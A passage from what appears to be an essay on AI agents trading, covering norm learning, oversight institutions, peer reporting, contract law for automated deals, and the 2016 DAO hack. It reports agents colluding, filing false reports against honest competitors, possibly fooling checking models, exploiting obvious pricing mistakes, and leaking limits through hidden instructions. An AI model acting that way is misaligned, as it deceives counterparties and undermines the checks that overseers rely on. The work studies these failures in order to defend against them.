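The agent that asks is competent to within 100 dollars. If agents could learn a custom only by breaking it and being punished, even the best newcomer would lose money at first, and ε could not be smaller than that loss.

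A competent agent can still be a cheat. If it knew that the growers would never hear about a deduction, it could keep the 3,000 dollars at no cost to its score. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore define a second quality, normative compliance, by an agent's "sanction regret":

```
sanction regret = sum over time of
    γ^t × (agent's punishable acts at time t
           - punishable acts at time t under π*)
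```

The discount factor γ gives later acts less weight. An agent that wrongly keeps the penalty after three floods has a regret of 3 before discounting, even if the growers found out about only one. Regret is hard to measure because the acts that nobody noticed are missing from the records.

### Learning by watching

Agents would need institutions less if they could pick up norms by watching, as people do. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can. A new agent joined two others that were debating difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if its messages followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and otherwise answered "No response." The 48 norms were arbitrary so that no model could know them from its training.

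Newcomers with only a memory of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they ran on a Claude Sonnet model. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that was designed to identify the norm and edit the newcomer's messages to fit it. This helped considerably, but the results varied with the model and the kind of norm.

Newcomers also copied personal habits that nobody enforced. In one version, the habits were long-winded, such as writing a sonnet before the answer, and the newcomer was limited to 200 words. The newcomers' norm-following and accuracy both dropped steeply, by more than half with the strongest model. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying takes more effort. In the valley, such an agent might conclude that buyers must stack crates with the labels facing the road, pay on Fridays and ask after the grower's mother, when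 only the crate stacking is a norm.

The test is severe because the newcomer could not ask what it had done wrong, and silence gave no hint. An annoyed grower would usually explain. But an agent that can ask has to know whose answer counts. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) studied this in a simulated farming village where "chieftains" announced which fruit to harvest and villagers criticised anyone who harvested the wrong one. Some agents had a component that tracked which chieftain's announcements predicted the criticism. When five villagers ignored the only chieftain, an agent with this component learned to ignore the announcements too. When there were several chieftains and the villagers obeyed one of them, it followed that one at least 90 per cent of the time. Agents without the component did worse at both tasks. This is a small demonstration, since the villagers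 followed fixed rules and each trial ran only three times, but it suggests that agents can identify an authority more easily than they can work out an unwritten rule.

### Whom an agent could ask

Some suitable institutions already exist for other purposes. Certificate authorities verify the identity of websites and can withdraw a certificate after a security failure. The Knight essay suggests they could also certify that an agent meets a standard of conduct, such as respecting local rules on civility. Current authorities cannot check an agent's behaviour. They would also need to confirm that the agent in use is the one they examined, because a retailer could obtain a certificate for a polite agent and then change its instructions.

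Reputation records link an agent's identity to what it has done over time. A growers' market could record which retailers kept flood penalties, and a grower's agent could check this before signing. This works only if agents treat a good record as a reason to cooperate, which the models in *CoopEval* mostly failed to do. The essay's other existing example is the shared register of digital fingerprints that platforms use to block known child abuse images. Platforms can check whether a file is on the register, but an excuse based on a flood can't be checked by matching fingerprints.

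For harder questions, Hadfield and her co-authors propose Model Specification Institutions, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels, juries and oversight boards would deliberate on what agents may do. Democratic procedures, rather than AI companies, would determine who the members are, much as the law governs how judges and jurors are chosen. In the valley, the members might include growers, buyers, pickers and shoppers.

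Such an institution would publish a document setting out its standards, a collection of example cases with rulings, and a reward model, which is a program that scores conduct and that developers can use in training. It would also run a service for questions that arise during a deal. The service could put a question to a jury or return a prediction of what a jury would decide, which the institution would keep checking against real verdicts. An exchange might look like this:

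```
question:    mud closed the river road a week after a flood;
             may the buyer keep the lateness penalty?
answer:      no, for the first four days (predicted)
confidence:  70 per cent
similar:     landslide case, jury voted 9 to 3 for relief
appeal:      jury sits on Thursday
```

### The supplier cases

The Knight essay applies the proposal to an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. The agent's instructions mention price, quality and reliability, and it handles too many suppliers for a person to review each choice. The essay then considers five situations that the instructions do not cover.

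| Situation | What the agent could ask | Whom it could ask |
|---|---|---|
| A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier | Do our standards allow this reason? | The trade association's institution |
| A long-standing supplier stands accused of not paying taxes | Has a court ruled, and does the ruling stand? | A state service that lists court orders |
| A supplier has won a court judgment against the retailer and wants payment before delivering | Is the judgment valid, and may we order again before paying? | The same service, then a jury |
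| A supplier's salesperson insults a racial group or a political party | Does this community expect buyers to react? | A local representative jury |
| A supplier with late deliveries offers something in return for a new contract | Is this a discount or a bribe? | A service run by licensed lawyers |

In the first case, the answer depends on the official's reason. If the supplier opposed the official's re-election, a general rule against political pressure is probably enough for the agent to refuse. If the official alleges unfair labour practices, the agent also has to check whether the allegation has been established in law. If the official complains that the supplier insulted a wealthy resident, a jury might have to decide whether the insult broke a norm of civility or the official is asking for special treatment for the rich.

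The unpaid judgment is equally valid whether the supplier or the retailer has more bargaining power, so an agent should ask the court service the same question in both cases. An agent that cares only about profit would instead pay a supplier the retailer can't replace and stall one that depends on the retailer's business. An agent also needs to tell the retailer about the debt, because the retailer may not know it exists.

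In the fifth case, the supplier might offer to lower its price, to falsely tell a regulator that the retailer's competitor sells unsafe products, or to pay money into the agent's own digital wallet. Offering a lower price is ordinary bargaining. The false report could help the retailer, so an agent that considered only the retailer's gain might accept it. The payment is a bribe to betray the retailer, and the agent should refuse and report it.

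An agent should find out what its community considers acceptable, and its own political views should play no part. One community may want buyers to drop a supplier whose salesperson insults a racial group, while another may consider such opinions irrelevant to trade. Hadfield and her co-authors also want agents to help with enforcement, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that defy court rulings.

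### Rules for the conversation

Well-meaning agents that know what is acceptable can still fail to reach agreement. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which honest agents arranged meetings between a professor and students. Agents running on GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 162 messages when arranging a single meeting between two people, because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after the booking. A professor's agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 failed every time it tried to arrange one meeting with three or more teaching assistants in separate conversations. When all its conversations were in one shared memory, it succeeded in 90 per cent of runs with seven assistants.

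A single bad participant did more damage. One agent that kept making excuses often prevented the meeting, because nobody had said how many people had to attend or who could postpone it. Agents also cancelled real commitments after another agent falsely told them the commitments were off.

Chugh and colleagues conclude that agents need a "social harness", a layer of software that manages their dealings with agents they have no reason to trust. It has five layers, which could serve the crate deal as follows:

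| Layer | Use in the crate deal |
|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | Messages carry a signature showing that the agent acts for the grower |
| Reliable, ordered messages | The grower, retailer and haulier see the same offers in the same order |
| Personal firewall | The retailer's agent does not act on a report that the road is closed unless the sender has authority to make it |
| Shared norms and contracts | After an offer comes an acceptance, a refusal or a counter-offer, and the exchange ends once both sides accept |
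| Institutions | An arbitrator can inspect signed records and suspend an agent that lied |

In the fourth layer, a "contract" is a formal set of rules for the conversation, such as who speaks next and who can authorise a delay. Engineers can check in advance whether these rules would let one side stall forever. This would have prevented much of the trouble with the meetings. It would not expose a false excuse from a grower's principal, because the agent would pass it on in good faith. The fifth layer deals with such cases afterwards. Chugh and colleagues have not built or tested the whole harness, and they leave open who would write the institutions' policies.

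### A record of the terms

An institution that rules on a deal needs to know what the agents agreed to. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for logging the terms agents accept (*Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*). The association maintains the standard with the technology company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among the founding contributors.

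A seller places a small file at a standard location on its website, and the file points to the terms of sale. Before paying, an agent downloads the terms and computes their fingerprint, a short code that changes if a single character of the text changes. If the fingerprint matches the one the seller quoted, the agent pays, and the payment record includes the fingerprint. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the retailer later produced a version of the crate contract without the flood clause, its fingerprint would not match the one in the payment record.

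The draft specification of the Legal Context Protocol has four levels. At the first, an agent finds the terms and accepts them by going ahead with the deal. The second adds the fingerprint, and the third adds a digital signature. The fourth connects the deal to services such as escrow and arbitration. The record itself never blocks a payment, but a service at the fourth level might.

The protocol leaves the content of the terms to the parties, and the American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable. A fingerprint can prove which terms an agent accepted, whether those terms allow night picking or rule it out. The protocol could still help with norms, because the parties can choose the governing law and how to settle disputes. The grower's agent could ask for terms that let the valley's fruit market decide what a flood excuses, and neither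 side could later deny having agreed to them.

### When agents report one another

Guidance may have little effect without consequences. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of agents run competing firms, which often divided the market between them. A written ban in the agents' instructions did not reliably help. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent when software used market data to apply a public list of penalties and ways to regain good standing. Instructions can help, as in ContractSim, where one sentence greatly reduced breaches, but a principal can remove them.

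Their software could watch the whole market, but in most trade someone has to report a breach. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied what happens when agents report their competitors. The simulated agents marketed products on social media, competed to answer users' questions, or fished from a shared lake. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and half the agents were good and half bad. Some of the bad agents had instructions to win at all costs, and a few versions of these instructions also encouraged them to misuse the reporting system. Other bad agents ran on a model that had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. All the agents had the norms in writing.

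Under the simplest scheme, a single report against an agent removed it from the market. Bad agents broke the norms and also filed false reports against honest competitors, even when nobody had trained or told them to. With the retrained models, honest agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones in two of the three simulations. The scheme did worse than random removal in five of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent.

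Having a small language model check each report improved the results in all 12, but false reporters could simply try again. Removing anyone whose report failed the check deterred abuse, though it punished an honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of lies. Ye and Steinhardt's sturdier design instead gives each agent a reliability score:

```
reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + ... + f))
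```

In this formula, v is the number of an agent's reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how heavily failures count. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. The sum in brackets makes each failure count more than the one before, so an agent cannot offset regular lies with regular true reports. The table shows the score of an agent whose reports are half true and half false, with k set to 3 where it applies.

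| How failures count | After 3 true and 3 false | After 10 true and 10 false |
|---|---|---|
| Same as successes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Three times as much | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Three times as much, and rising | 0.21 | 0.07 |

An agent is checked only when the scores of those reporting it add up to at least 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but it would take ten from agents with a score of 0.07. Agents that make false reports stay in the market but lose their influence over which other agents stay. This design came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in 8 it needed less checking than a scheme that examined every report.

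Real markets have few purely good or bad members. A clever agent might also learn to fool the checking model, which the simulations did not test. The rising penalty may be hard on small traders. A grower whose first three complaints fail drops to about 0.10 and needs 17 successful complaints to get back to 0.5. A grower who sells to two supermarkets may never have that many complaints to make.

### Who runs the institution

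A body that classifies conduct has power over everyone who relies on it, so the strongest firms have the most reason to take it over. One example in the Knight essay is an institution founded by a retailers' trade association. That arrangement suits a rule against political pressure, since retailers share an interest in resisting officials. But if the same association ruled on flood penalties, its members would be deciding cases that affect their own income. Growers and pickers would need seats on the body, and juries drawn by lot for each case would be harder to lobby than a standing board.

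Certificates carry a similar risk, because a supermarket could demand one that only expensive agents can obtain. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes requiring platforms to justify restrictions on agents by pointing to actual or reasonably expected harm. A supermarket could then exclude a grower's agent for sending fake invoices but not for being cheap.

Juries are too expensive for most disputes. Twelve jurors at 100 dollars each cost 1,200 dollars, which is too much to spend on a 500-dollar penalty. If forty contracts contain the same flood clause, one verdict can guide them all at 30 dollars per contract, and predicted verdicts cost even less. But predictions are least reliable in new situations, where agents most need help. For frequent small deals, Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* guidance suggests checking around the time of payment that what was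 delivered matches what was promised, because arbitration afterwards would cost more than it recovers.

A delayed verdict matters more for conduct than for money. The fruit can't wait for a jury, but the disputed 3,000 dollars can stay in escrow until Thursday. If an agent has pickers work through the harvest festival and the verdict goes against it, the work can't be undone, so the agent should assume the answer is no until it hears otherwise. Setting up the institutions could take far longer than deciding any case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers from several countries, includes Model Specification Institutions among the designs to work on. Its contributors doubt that existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

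The hardest objection is about who has the right to decide. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) contrasts democratic approaches, in which the people affected decide what AI should conform to, with approaches that defer to experts. A panel of ethicists might give newcomers to the valley a fairer hearing than their neighbours would, but the neighbours never chose the panel and can't remove it. Hadfield and her co-authors rely partly on consent, since retailers would be free to stay out of a trade association's scheme. The pickers have no such choice, because they are bound by whatever the retailer and the grower sign. Rules about pickers' hours should therefore come from a body they can vote for, such as a legislature or an elected local council, and the trade's own institution should decide only what retailers and growers are entitled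 to settle between themselves.

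## How the law treats deals made by software

Legislatures and courts have long decided what traders may agree between themselves. Contract law determines whether two parties have made a deal, which customs are part of it and which terms a judge will refuse to enforce. But it developed for people who could read what they signed, and the retailer and the grower may never read the crate contract.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

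In the United States, the crate contract is probably binding anyway. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, covers any "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Its central rule, as enacted in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, is that two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* (2026), 49 of the 50 states have adopted the act. New York, the exception, has its own statute, which incorporates the substance of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's analysis. The E-SIGN Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, also recognises contracts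 made by electronic agents if the law can attribute the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

A contract normally requires each side to intend it. The drafters of the 1999 act reasoned that this intention comes from programming and using the machine. English law had already reached a similar result in a 1971 car park case, where the judge Lord Denning said that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by having it ready to take money, and the driver accepts by putting money in. A purchase from Szabo's vending machine forms a contract in the same way.

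The drafters also foresaw software that would learn from experience and devise its own instructions, and they left courts to interpret the act accordingly. The act seems unlikely to be replaced soon. The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote it, announced seven new committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), none of them on electronic agents.

The act also lets a person cancel a deal after making a mistake with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. Sellers cannot exclude this right in their terms. The Future of Privacy Forum cites it as a reason for shopping agents to ask for confirmation before they buy. But the right covers only mistakes made by humans. If the grower's own agent enters 1 dollar instead of 10, the grower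 must rely on the general law of mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the Model Law, a court may not reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it, because its terms are in computer code, or because they depend on changing data, such as an oracle's reports. According to the guide, code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere. Using an automated system does not excuse anyone from obeying the law.

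A model law has no force until a state enacts it, so the grower could rely on this one only if the country whose law governs the contract had done so. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this model law and other recent ones. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce took decades to spread to more than 100 jurisdictions.

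### Who answers for the agent

If the retailer's agent makes a bad deal, the retailer may want to say that the software acted on its own. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a small-claims tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars.

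UNCITRAL's model law follows the same principle. The two sides can agree in advance on how to attribute an agent's acts. Otherwise, the law attributes an act to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A judge can consider who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The retailer remains responsible even if the result was unexpected, because the guide treats automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) endorse a Stanford white paper's similar argument that an agent's autonomy should not by itself leave a gap in responsibility.

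An agent may also exceed its instructions. Suppose the retailer set a limit of 12 dollars a crate and its agent agreed to 13. If the agent were a human buyer, the retailer would usually be bound as long as it had led the grower to believe the buyer could agree to such a price. A court would probably treat software similarly. The retailer could protect itself by showing the grower's agent the 12-dollar limit, but then it would probably pay 12. It would do better to publish a looser ceiling, such as 15 dollars, which would still prevent a disastrous deal.

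The retailer may want to recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent. The model law leaves such claims to other law, and suppliers often disclaim responsibility in their terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on the user. Evidence may also be a problem. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* asks what happens when nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. A log of the accepted terms, like the one the Legal Context Protocol provides, would solve only part of this problem.

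### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known case about a mistake between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98 per cent of the trades that kept its market supplied with offers. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program stopped working, and over the next six days the list of offers to trade the currency ether for bitcoin emptied.

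B2C2, a trading firm, also used a program on the exchange. The program normally based its prices on other traders' offers, but its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the market was empty. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. On 19 April the shortage of offers led Quoine's software to calculate that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin.

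Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible, so Quoine needed a legal reason to undo the trades. It argued its customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known about it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if one side acted unconscionably and should have known of the other's mistake.

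Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. They found no mistake about a term, because both sides' programs had set prices as designed. The customers' mistake was assuming that the exchange would work. No person had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had first set it much higher, then cut it to 50 bitcoin, and then cut it again.

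Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought it made no sense to ask what Boonen had foreseen, and would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have believed on learning the facts. B2C2 had in effect answered that question the morning after the trades, when it emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine cancel the trades because they were easy to reverse and nobody else had yet relied on them.

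The majority's approach makes trades more predictable, which matters in a market where a buyer may resell a coin within seconds. Mance's approach suits the crate contract better, because a twelve-week fruit contract rarely needs that much certainty. Someone could correct an absurd price before the first lorry leaves.

### When no programmer chose the words

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Agents built on language models usually aren't deterministic, and nobody writes their offers in advance. The trial judge had remarked that the law would need to develop for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

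Suppose the grower's agent offers 1 dollar a crate instead of 10, and the retailer's agent notes in its private reasoning that this must be a mistake but accepts anyway. If the deal stands, the grower loses 84,000 dollars over the season. The table shows how four legal approaches might treat the mistake.

| Approach | What matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore majority's test, applied unchanged | What the programmer or operator knew before the deal was made | The deal stands |
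| Mance's test | What a person would have believed on learning the facts | The grower can cancel |
| Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law | Whether the offer was reasonably unforeseeable for the grower, and whether the retailer knew or should have known that the grower did not expect it | The retailer cannot rely on the offer |
| Rule for human employees | What the agent itself noticed | The grower can cancel |

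The majority's test would fail here because the people who trained the model never thought about crates, and the retailer only told its agent to get a low price. A retailer could even gain by not watching its agent too closely. The rule for employees would prevent this, because the law generally treats an employer as knowing what its staff learn on the job. But that rule fits poorly with the idea that an agent is only a tool. It would also make the result depend on a record of the agent's reasoning, which may be incomplete, and the retailer may not keep one.

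Article 8 avoids the problem because a judge can decide what the retailer should have known without deciding what the software "knew". However, states that enact the model law can leave Article 8 out, and the parties can agree to exclude it. It also helps only when the result is unexpected. If a hidden instruction makes the retailer's agent reveal its 12-dollar limit, and the grower then holds out for 12, the price is still within the range the retailer expected, so the retailer would have to show fraud instead.

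Trade custom can help a court decide whether a mistake was obvious. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal discusses, sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece. The trade normally priced skins by the piece, which helped persuade the judge that the buyer could not have taken the offer seriously. An agent with data on normal fruit prices would have as little excuse for treating an obviously mistaken price as a real offer.

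### How custom becomes part of a contract

American law also lets custom add to a contract's terms. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most sales of goods between firms, recognises a "usage of trade", a practice regular enough in a trade for people to expect it in a particular deal. A judge can use it to explain or supplement the written terms. A judge can also use the two sides' earlier dealings, so a retailer that has always forgiven flood delays may have trouble refusing to forgive the next one.

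In *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Co. v Shell Oil Co.* (1981), a paving company in Hawaii had a contract to buy asphalt at Shell's posted price on the day of delivery. Shell raised that price from 44 to 76 dollars a ton. Local suppliers customarily charged the old price for work that a paver had already bid for. A jury decided that Shell had to do the same, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. The grower could similarly argue that "500 dollars for each day late" means each day after the customary grace period.

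A program weakens this argument because it counts from the first day, and an express term overrides custom where the two cannot both apply. The grower would have a better chance if the contract also contained prose, as ClawBank's did, because a judge could then treat the program as a faulty implementation of it. Amir Bushansky, in *Smart Contracts: Doctrinal Restoration and a Synthesized Theory of Contract Law*, argues that smart contracts return to the formal contract law of the nineteenth century, which took little account of context or relationships. Bushansky adds that such contracts cannot handle physical goods on their own, so the parties to the crate contract would still depend on ordinary courts.

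Some traders do not want judges to enforce their customs. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein found in 1996 that arbitrators in the American grain trade applied written terms strictly, although merchants often treated each other more leniently. On her account, merchants follow one set of norms while they hope to continue a relationship and another once it has broken down. A retailer might forgive a delay caused by a flood, but stop doing so if a court could then require it to. The two agents should therefore record whether a grace period is a right or a favour.

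### Terms that a court can undo

Courts refuse to enforce some terms that both sides clearly agreed to. With a paper contract, the refusal often settles the matter because the money is never paid. A smart contract may have already made the payment, so the side that paid has to sue for a refund and prove that the term was invalid.

The limit on penalties is the easiest for a programmer to anticipate. American courts enforce an agreed sum if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm, and strike it out if it is unreasonably large. A deduction of 500 dollars a day would probably survive, since late fruit costs the retailer about that much. The fine for careless packing is more doubtful. If only one delivery in ten is inspected, the fine must be more than 10 dollars a crate to deter it, and a court might call that a penalty because careless packing costs the retailer only 2 dollars.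 If the inspector opened half of the deliveries, a fine just above 2 dollars would work and would roughly match the harm. English law is more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an 85-pound charge for overstaying in a free car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available.

A court will also not help anyone carry out an illegal bargain. The program could enforce the legal limit on pesticide residue by requiring a laboratory certificate before it paid for fruit, but it would not detect a change to that limit in week six. Judges traditionally refuse to undo an illegal deal, so the grower would keep any money the program had already paid. However, in *Patel v Mirza* (2016), the UK Supreme Court ordered a man to repay 620,000 pounds that he had been given to bet on shares with inside information but had never bet.

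Unconscionability concerns bargains that have oppressive terms and were reached unfairly. The standard American example is *Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). A shop sold furniture on credit under a clause that kept a customer's earlier purchases as security until she had paid for everything. When she missed payments on a stereo, the shop tried to take back things she had bought years before. An appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce such terms and sent the case back for further review. Software can flag an extreme price, but detecting whether somebody had a real choice would be harder. A grower whose weak agent accepted 8.10 dollars would probably lose, because courts seldom release businesses from poor bargains. The Singapore Court of Appeal describes a narrow version of the doctrine, which requires that the other side exploited an infirmity of the complaining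 party, such as poverty combined with ignorance. A court that found a term unconscionable could cancel or limit it and order repayment.

Good faith is much harder to put into code. The Uniform Commercial Code requires it in performing and enforcing every contract, and defines it as being honest and following reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Suppose the retailer keeps the loading bay full on Tuesday so that the grower's lorry cannot unload until Wednesday. The scanner correctly records a Wednesday delivery, and the program deducts 500 dollars. A rule that recorded when the lorry arrived at the gate would prevent this trick, but not others. A judge could order the retailer to return the money, because a party may not profit from a delay it caused. English law has no general duty of good faith, although its courts have found one in some long-term contracts.

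The flood might excuse the grower's delay under the doctrine of frustration, which American lawyers call impracticability. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), an English court excused the owner of a music hall from hiring it out after it burned down. An American seller may escape liability for a delay if an event that both sides assumed would not happen makes performance impracticable. The grower would have a weak case under either country's law, because the river closes the road most springs, so both sides could foresee it, and the hill road stays open. In England, frustration would also end the whole contract, which would not help two parties who want to continue after a six-day delay. A flood clause would protect the grower better, and the trade's custom already allows more leeway than the law does.

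After the code has run, a court has more power over the people involved than over the program. It can order the retailer to pay money back or to make a second transaction that reverses the first. It may also award damages instead of ordering the return of the asset. In the Quoine case, the trial judge refused to order the return of the bitcoin because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. None of these remedies works against an anonymous counterparty that the grower cannot find.

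A British act of December 2025 confirms that a digital asset can be property even if it fits neither of the traditional categories, which may help owners claim back the asset itself. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires smart contracts for sharing data to include a way to stop or interrupt them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to drop this rule. The rule would not have covered the crate contract, which is for fruit, but a stop button that both sides or a court could use would still be worth including.

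### Agents designed to follow the law

A human buyer may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of punishment. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would loyally break the law for their principals. Holding only the principal responsible may not be enough, because victims may be unable to find or sue the principal, and any penalty comes after the harm. They propose designing agents to refuse illegal orders, and argue that the law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights. Such an agent would refuse to buy fruit over the residue limit even if the retailer told it to.

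*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, takes a broader view of what designers can learn from law. Agents could comply with legal rules, use legal methods of interpretation, and adopt structures that lawyers developed to handle problems of trust. In the crate deal, an agent could interpret "some leeway" as a judge might, by considering the phrase's purpose, earlier deliveries and trade custom. It could also borrow from the law on human representatives, who must serve their principals loyally but may not commit fraud for them.

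Law comes from institutions that people can challenge and change, while a company's list of values usually doesn't. But an agent could obey every law and still be a bad trading partner. No statute requires the retailer to return 3,000 dollars after a flood or to respect a harvest festival. Law may even require less than the norm of keeping one's word. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that a legal duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. An agent that reasoned this way might break a contract whenever damages would cost less than keeping it, or whenever the grower was unlikely to sue.

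Law can also improve on social norms. A custom of denying newcomers a grace period, for example, may be based on their ethnic origin. A United States statute from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in making and enforcing private contracts, and courts have applied it to discrimination based on ancestry. An agent that follows the law would have to reject such a custom, no matter how many buyers supported it.

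When the law refers to custom, an agent has to understand both the law and the custom. For example, it has to know how honest buyers in the valley behave to judge whether keeping the flood penalty meets "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing."

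## How binding contracts can harm people

An agent that knows the law and the customs of its trade can still sign a smart contract with a mistake in it, and the program will carry out the mistake as reliably as the terms the parties intended. A smart contract without mistakes can also harm people who never signed it.

### The DAO

Members of The DAO, the investment fund that lost its money to an attacker in 2016, bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and were supposed to vote on what the fund should invest in. The fund raised more than 150 million dollars that May. On 17 June somebody began draining it, and Morris (2016) put the loss at over 60 million dollars, about a third of the fund. (Lower estimates reflect the fall in ether's price as the news spread.)

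A member who wanted to leave could move their share into a "child" fund. In simplified form, the program did this:

```
when a member asks to leave:
    check the member's balance
    send out that much ether
    set the member's balance to zero
```

The recipient of the ether can itself be a program, which runs as soon as the money arrives. The attacker's program requested more ether each time it ran. The fund had not yet updated the balance, so each request passed the check and the fund sent more ether. Fortune (2026) compares the fault to a cash machine that dispenses cash before deducting it from the account. Swapping the last two lines would have prevented the attack.

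The crate program could contain the same fault. If it paid the grower 10,000 dollars before marking the week as paid, a dishonest grower's software could collect all 120,000 dollars after one delivery.

Expert review did not prevent the hack of The DAO. According to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), an audit of Ethereum had already described this type of fault, and the designer of the programming language had looked over the fund's code.

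It was unclear whether the attacker had broken the agreement. An open letter claimed that its writer had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether" by using a feature of the contract. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, doubted the letter's digital signature, so the attacker may not have written it. Whoever wrote it, the fund's own terms gave the argument some support. Bitcoin Magazine quotes the fund's website, which stated that the terms were those in the code and that no other document could modify them. Hacking Distributed added that there was no separate description of what the program was meant to do, and without one it is hard to call anything the program does a fault.

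For the crates, one line of prose that overrides the code would be enough: "The grower receives at most 10,000 dollars for each week's delivery."

### Undoing the loss

The fund's exit rules kept ether in a child fund for weeks, including the stolen ether, which made a rescue possible. A group of volunteers called Robin Hood used the time to try to steal the money back, and partly succeeded (Fortune, 2016). The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that splits the network if some of its users refuse it. CoinDesk's *'Will ETH Survive?'* (2022) quotes an Ethereum insider who warned during the attack that without a fork "this damage will be permanent and the ecosystem will die".

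Others thought a fork would defeat the purpose of the technology. A post on Hacking Distributed raised the question of how a smart contract is better than a paper one if users can reverse it. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one", and that the foundation could not make the decision alone. A vote among ether holders determined whether the main software would adopt the fork by default.

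The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, where members could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. Other people's payments stayed as they were. Roughly 85 per cent of miners, who run the computers that process transactions, adopted the change. A minority kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic, which declared that it stood by the record's immutability (Ethereum Classic, 2016).

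The minority's slogan was "code is law". *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* (Arvicco, 2016) explains that the slogan meant only that blockchain transactions are final, and had nothing to do with contract or criminal law. On that reading, someone could oppose the fork and still think the attacker, if identified, should have to return the money.

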